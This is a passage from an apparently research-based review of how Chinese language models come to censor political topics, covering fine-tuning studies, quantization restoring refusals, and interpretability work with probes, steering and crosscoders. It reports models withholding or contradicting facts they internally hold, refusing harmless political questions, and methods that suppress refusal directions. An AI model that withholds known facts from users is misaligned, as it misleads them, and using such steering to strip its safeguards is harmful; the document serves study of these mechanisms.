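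If Rager and colleagues' result holds, it is strong evidence that post-training alone can make an American model refuse Chinese political subjects. Meta had finished pretraining the model before DeepSeek fine-tuned it, so gaps in a Chinese corpus can't explain why one version refuses and the other answers. DeepSeek's version also became more cautious in general, refusing some requests about drug use and academic dishonesty that Llama accepted. This general caution could account for part of the political change, but only some nonpolitical categories changed, while every political category did.

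Rager and colleagues' method can't show whether DeepSeek intended these refusals. The company may have accidentally passed on some of R1's political answers while trying to pass on only its reasoning skills.

### Retraining a Chinese model on factual answers

Developers have also fine-tuned censored models on uncensored answers to remove the censorship. The best-known result is *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in multiple languages.

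eWeek describes how the answers changed. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave an analysis that included the risk of Chinese export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human and AI judges looking for evasive or sanitized answers, and reports that its mathematics and reasoning remained on par with R1's.

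Independent researchers also found that the refusals had disappeared, at least from the version Perplexity had evaluated. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers when they asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API. Rager and colleagues found none in the full-precision copy of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version.

They got a different result after quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The 8-bit copy of the 70B model refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that the full-precision copy answered. When asked about Tiananmen, it skipped its reasoning and gave a standard refusal. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the quantized version. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025, and Naseh and colleagues may have tested the API after that date.

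The refusals returned, which suggests that retraining had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding the weights may have cancelled enough of the changes to restore the original behaviour. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a model that seems free of restrictions in one format may still have them in another.

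R1 1776 answers more questions than R1, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 questions with the original R1's answers when prompted to reason. They used two AI judges: GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answers more factual in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 also rated the original model's answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high about 70% of the time.

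Given these results, R1 1776 is a doubtful substitute for the model DeepSeek would have built without political restrictions. Perplexity's training set taught it to discuss Chinese politics at length, and may also have given it a critical tone or a habit of guessing. A researcher who compared R1's answers with R1 1776's would therefore be measuring the effects of Perplexity's choices as well as DeepSeek's.

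More recently, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did something similar with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, adapting it to Japanese and tuning it to reduce unnecessary refusals and bias. The model's score rose from 34.1% to 56.3% on the company's own test of whether answers avoid favouring any one country's values. Sakana AI reports that the model kept the original's strong reasoning performance. Because the release combines the Japanese training with the political tuning, the two scores can't be used to separate their effects.

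### Why removal doesn't reveal the cause

Lin presents the versions of R1 made by retraining, editing or compressing its weights as a case that helps separate pretraining from post-training. But successful retraining can't by itself show which stage produced a restriction, because it would work on restrictions from several sources. Suppose one model refuses because its developer trained it to, another copied refusals from a teacher model, and a third repeats the official account because its corpus contained little else. After training on 40,000 factual answers, all three would probably discuss June 1989. Waight and colleagues saw something close to the third case when post-training in Chinese weakened the slant that Llama 2 had acquired from state media in continued pretraining.

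The amount of training doesn't identify the source of the censorship either. Perplexity used an average of about 130 prompts per topic to remove censorship from R1, while ten answers were enough to make Qwen censor Taiwan, but nothing indicates that Perplexity looked for the smallest number that would work. R1 is also about 90 times larger than the Qwen model, and Perplexity's 40,000 prompts covered several languages.

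Experiments that remove censorship need a control for the effect of further training itself. Ball and Hackemann (2026) note in *Position* that post-training changes are shallower than pretraining changes and that later training can undo them. Fine-tuning R1 on 40,000 prompts about cooking or tax law might also have removed some of its restrictions. Researchers could check for this effect in models built on Qwen, of which Ito and Takaguchi (2025) report more than 100,000 in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*. Many of the developers presumably had no interest in politics, so their models could show how much censorship survives ordinary fine-tuning.

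Researchers can also retrain a model without giving it any political facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tunes censored Chinese models on data that encourages honesty about unrelated subjects. If a model then correctly describes the events of June 1989, it must have learned about them before the fine-tuning. That would rule out missing knowledge as the reason for the answer it gave before, but the model could still have learned to prefer the official account.

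### A controlled experiment on a Western model

No one appears to have published a study that deliberately trains a Western model to censor and compares it with a matched control trained to refuse nonpolitical questions. In November 2025, Yadav and colleagues still listed the effect of distillation on refusals as future research. DeepSeek's Llama models come closest in that they started from a Western model, but DeepSeek didn't design them as an experiment and hasn't released the training data.

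Haselhorst and colleagues used the most similar method. To test their detection technique, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show four narrow behaviours. One was to favour redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Their training sets included prompts that resembled the trigger but called for a normal answer, to teach the model when not to show the behaviour. The Taiwan experiment included no such examples, which may be one reason its censorship spread.

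A full experiment would fine-tune copies of a Western base model on the same general instructions and answers. It would then train every copy except the baseline on an equal number of additional examples of similar length.

| Additional examples | What the copy is for |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Questions on restricted Chinese subjects, all refused | Shows the effect of training to refuse |
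| The same questions, with the government's account | Shows the effect of training in state framing |
| The same questions, with accurate answers | Shows the effect of seeing these subjects in training at all |
| Harmless questions on nonpolitical Chinese subjects, such as porcelain, all refused | Shows whether any narrow refusal training spreads in the same way |
| Questions on similar political events in other countries, all refused | Shows whether the results are specific to China |
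| Requests for dangerous help, all refused | Shows the effect of general safety tuning |

The copy trained to refuse questions about porcelain is the matched control that existing work lacks. If training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen also made it refuse questions about Tibet, but training a copy to refuse questions about porcelain did not make it refuse questions about silk, the first model would have learned something about politics and not just about refusing. For the copy trained on dangerous requests, researchers could use examples from the safety training data of Tulu 3, an American model based on Llama. That data is public and covers 36 topics.

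The number of examples should range from the ten that worked in the Taiwan experiment to the number Chinese companies use. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the Chinese regulator expects companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is far more than the 500 refusal questions in the national standard. A realistic set would include a few thousand political refusals mixed with a similar number of other refusals.

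Researchers would test each copy in Chinese and English on new questions about the trained subjects, other restricted subjects, foreign politics and ordinary facts. They would score refusals, state framing and errors separately, and could then compare the results with those of commercial models. For example, DeepSeek often got the key facts wrong in Pan and Xu's study. If a Llama trained only to refuse also began to make such errors, DeepSeek's errors could be a side effect of refusal training. If the Llama refused some questions but answered the rest accurately, DeepSeek's errors would need another explanation, such as training in state framing or gaps in its corpus.

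A match would show that a certain kind of training can produce the pattern, not that DeepSeek used it. Training the same set of copies from a Chinese base model would show whether a Chinese corpus changes how much training is needed. Each copy would need several training runs with different random samples to measure how much the results vary by chance. Seven copies, four sizes of training set and three runs each would come to about 75 runs per base model. Naseh and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on four graphics processors, so a university laboratory could run an experiment of this size.

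## Evidence from inside the models

Fine-tuning experiments show what a given kind of training can do to a model. Researchers can also examine finished Chinese models by reading or changing their activations.

Evidence from inside a model can help answer two questions. The first is whether a model that gives a false or empty answer about June 1989 lacks the facts, as a gap in its training data would predict, or has learned them but leaves them out of its answers. The second is whether the same mechanism produces its refusals of political questions and its refusals to explain how to build a bomb. A shared mechanism would be consistent with political refusals being a by-product of general safety tuning, but a developer could also have trained both kinds of refusal together.

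### Facts that models know and deny

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* covers 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and had a second American model check them. They then put each question ten times to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion weights and one with 8 billion, and recorded which facts the answers stated, omitted or contradicted.

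The models often gave a false answer on one run and a correct one on another. Many of the facts are too specific to guess, such as the Goddess of Democracy statue being a symbol of the 1989 protests. The 8-billion-parameter model's ordinary answers included 26% of the facts. After further training on data that contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, its answers included 73%, so the model already contained many of the facts it had left out. The other 27% may be missing from the model, still suppressed, or not called for by the questions.

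Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful. This supports the concern that almost any further training can weaken censorship, so not all of the rise in truthfulness can be credited to training for honesty.

The researchers had the models judge the accuracy of their own false answers, to see whether they treated those answers as true. The censored models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. A model that had learned only the official account should have rated it as accurate, so this result suggests withholding rather than sincere error. The test included only answers that were clearly true or clearly false, so it doesn't show how well a model would recognize the half-truths typical of state framing.

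The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. The researchers picked questions that Qwen3-32B often got wrong, but preferred those with a mix of true and false answers to those it always refused, which favours facts the model has learned. All 12 subjects are also well known, whereas Pan and Xu's list includes a protest in a single village, where a gap in the training data is much more plausible. The study establishes that models withhold some facts, but can't show what share of their political errors this explains.

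The finding also holds for larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 contained many facts that their ordinary answers omitted or contradicted.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to look for knowledge inside the model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects from 24 matched prompts on other subjects. The probes scored 100% at every layer tested in all nine models.

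That is weak evidence of a special internal marker for political sensitivity, because probes that Frank trained on two of the models distinguished food from technology just as well. When Frank shuffled the labels for one of those models, Qwen3-8B, so that they no longer had anything to do with politics, the probes still reached 100% accuracy at nearly every layer.

The probe's perfect accuracy on its training prompts is not evidence of what the model has learned. In a model of this size, each prompt produces about 4,096 numbers, and the probe can give each one its own weight. With that many adjustable weights and only 48 labels to match, some combination will almost always fit, even if the labels are random.

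A better test uses prompts that the probe has not seen. With shuffled labels, accuracy on such prompts fell to about 50%, or chance. Frank also trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Across eight models, accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%, so the models represent something that Tiananmen, Tibet and the other subjects have in common.

These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini when averaged over a range of layers set in advance. Some of the held-out subjects also had very few prompts. Hong Kong had only two, one sensitive and one control.

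A model can recognize a sensitive subject without restricting it. Yi-1.5-9B recognized these subjects but never refused the English prompts. Phi-4-mini also recognized them, and a model can learn from ordinary news that they are contentious in China. Recognition also doesn't show that a model contains information about what happened in 1989.

### Suppressing the political direction

Frank tested whether this internal signal affects answers by suppressing it. For each model, Frank subtracted the average activation for the ordinary prompts from the average for the sensitive ones. This gave a direction in the space of activations, which Frank suppressed while the model wrote its answer. The test is causal because the weights and the prompt stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the intervention. Frank also suppressed directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction,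 to check whether disturbing the activations in other ways would have the same effect.

According to Frank, three of the four models then gave mostly factual answers: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini, and a 7-billion-weight distilled version of R1. Human reviewers classified 96 answers from these three models, 32 for each condition. The table leaves out a few minor categories.

| Type of answer | No change | Political direction suppressed | Safety direction suppressed |
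|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive on China | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |

Nearly half of the 32 answers were accurate before the intervention, and suppressing the political direction added only two more. Suppressing a direction for general safety refusals raised the number of at least partly factual answers to 25, compared with 24 for the political direction. These results are weak evidence that the political direction had been keeping facts out of the answers.

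The effect on refusals looks stronger. Frank reports that suppressing the political direction eliminated refusals, while none of the control directions changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points. But the distilled R1 had given only two refusals in 48 answers, and Phi-4-mini only three. The effect also depended on which prompts the direction was based on. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing a direction based on Tiananmen prompts eliminated refusals on that subject, but suppressing one based on eight subjects reduced the overall rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

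Qwen3-8B was the exception among the four models. With its political direction suppressed, it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers campaign of the 1950s with Waterloo. Frank classifies 72% of its answers as invented, and only 1% were accurate. In the published breakdown, 39% described the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date, so the 72% seems to include another 14% that lost track of the subject and gave generic text.

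Frank attributes this to the model storing facts about the subject along the same direction as the restriction. This is plausible because the direction comes from comparing prompts about Chinese politics with prompts about other things, so it may also encode whether a question concerns China.

The strength of the intervention may have contributed as well. Frank used this formula:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

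Here h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A strength of 1 would remove the component along v. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse the component and make it up to 19 times as large. A change that large could disrupt the model's representation of the question's subject even if the model had learned the facts. Suppressing the safety direction never made the model describe a wrong event, but that direction is less related to the question's subject.

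The invented answers are therefore poor evidence that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts. In Sanchez's test, the model's base version preferred the true statement on eight of nine neutrally worded items.

### Whether political and safety refusals share a mechanism

Frank also used cosine similarity to compare the political direction with the safety direction, which came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It stayed at about 0.05 in the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, it was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to around zero in the late ones.

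The high figure for GLM depends on the choice of political prompts. When Frank used a broader set, it dropped to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The number of safety prompts also affects the estimates. Yi's figure fell from 0.83 with eight pairs to 0.06 with 120.

The low cosines may show only that Chinese politics and dangerous requests are different subjects. Phi-4-mini's two directions were also nearly unrelated, though it has presumably had no Chinese censorship training. Both kinds of prompt could still lead to refusal through the same later steps in a model.

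There is some evidence of this in Qwen3-8B, but it is inconsistent. Frank reports that suppressing the safety direction also removed political refusals, yet the breakdown of answers from that intervention still lists 35% as refusals.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined the later steps more closely by studying attention heads, the components that pass information between the tokens of a prompt. Frank swapped the activations of individual heads between sensitive and ordinary prompts. The sensitive ones were political prompts for Qwen3-8B and harmful requests for Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one head in a middle layer appeared to help start a signal towards refusal, which later heads strengthened. Disabling the first head weakened the contribution of five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

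Political and safety refusals may therefore be organized similarly. But Frank studied them in different models, so the results can't show whether one model uses the same heads for both. Testing political and harmful prompts in the same model would answer that more directly. Qwen3-8B also refused only nine of the 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen, so Frank was largely measuring an internal tendency to refuse rather than actual refusals.

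Work on a larger model is better evidence that political and safety refusals can be separated. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) changed the activations of Qwen3-Next-80B so that it stopped refusing political questions but still refused harmful requests in a standard safety test. If one mechanism controlled both kinds of refusal, the safety refusals should have disappeared too. The mechanisms could still partly overlap.

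A model can have a separate political component without Chinese censorship. Yadav and colleagues erased the concept of politics from the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and its refusal rate on politically sensitive prompts fell from 63% to 15%. Damage to the model may explain part of this drop, since the same procedure stopped another Meta model from working at all. Even so, an American model's refusals may depend heavily on whether a request is political.

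### A feature for the Chinese government's position

Probes and directions require the researcher to choose a subject first, but a crosscoder can find differences between two models without one. It learns a large set of recurring patterns, called features, from which it can reconstruct both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a version in which the two models share most of the features and each has some reserved for it alone.

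The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both Chinese models. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers turned the feature up, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they turned it down, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Ratings of the answers to 30 prompts showed the same pattern. Steering Llama in the same way had almost no effect.

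The more truthful answers are further evidence that the model had learned facts that it normally left out of its answers. The experiment also links refusal with state framing, since changing one feature could replace a refusal with either propaganda or a more truthful answer. If the same feature exists in other Qwen models, it might help explain why newer versions refuse less and use more state framing.

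The researchers found the main feature in Qwen every time they repeated the training, but narrower features, such as one for China's claim to Taiwan, appeared in only some runs. The two Chinese models are not independent examples, because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3. The search was also only partly open-ended. The crosscoder found the features without guidance, but the researchers then picked out potentially concerning ones, and earlier work had led them to expect political features.

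The American models had comparable features. One in Llama produced answers claiming American superiority. Another, in GPT-OSS-20B, controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and turning it up made the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. So a feature that favours one country or triggers refusals on one subject is not in itself a sign of state censorship.

### Skipping the reasoning

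DeepSeek's distilled R1 models respond differently to political and harmful prompts in a way that researchers can see from the output alone. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but sometimes they leave the reasoning section empty. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) measured how often this happened with 1,455 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and 513 harmful prompts.

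| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning: sensitive | Skipped reasoning: harmful | Refused: sensitive | Refused: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.8% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 75.3% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 74.8% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 25.7% |

The models nearly always reasoned before responding to harmful requests, even when they went on to refuse, but they usually skipped the reasoning for political prompts. Between 33% and 44% of the answers to political prompts skipped the reasoning but contained no typical refusal phrase, and many of these followed the government's position. General safety tuning alone should have produced the same pattern for both kinds of prompt.

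The refusal rates are harder to compare. Most of the sensitive prompts seem to come from the public collection that Naseh and colleagues found unsuitable because an American model also declined most of it. Some others were included because an older Qwen model had refused them. But the harmful content in the political prompts can't easily explain the skipped reasoning, since harmful requests rarely caused it.

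These results also help explain the disagreement about distilled models. Naseh and colleagues had found censored answers to only about 0.3% of their questions in the same three models. Cyberey and Evans found much higher rates. They ended each prompt with the marker that opens the reasoning section, so the model could close the section at once. Their results support the suspicion that Naseh and colleagues' setup had started the reasoning automatically and so hidden much of the censorship. This isn't certain, because the two teams also used different questions and definitions of a censored answer.

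### When a mechanism entered the model

Locating a mechanism doesn't show when the model acquired it. Pretraining and post-training can both change the weights in every layer, so an attention head in a middle layer could have acquired its role during either. A feature for the Chinese government's position might have formed while the model learned to predict articles from state media, and post-training might then have made the model use it when answering questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes no claim about whether explicit training or the data produced the features it reports.

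Researchers could look for the same mechanism in the base version of Qwen3-8B. If turning up the feature there also produced propaganda, the representation existed before post-training, even if the base model rarely used it. If nothing happened, post-training would be the more likely source. The crosscoder may not be suited to this test, because the researchers had trouble isolating features when they tried it on a base model and its fine-tuned version. The closest existing evidence is the activation-matching study by Haselhorst and colleagues, which compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that sensitive Chinese subjects stood out, though only modestly.

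It is easier to tell when the distilled models learned to skip their reasoning on political prompts. They began as ordinary Qwen models, which did not write their reasoning in DeepSeek's format. DeepSeek's fine-tuning taught them to open and close a reasoning section, so they must have learned to leave it empty during that fine-tuning or after it. Qwen's earlier training could still have influenced which prompts triggered this, because the models may have grouped these political subjects together before DeepSeek trained them.
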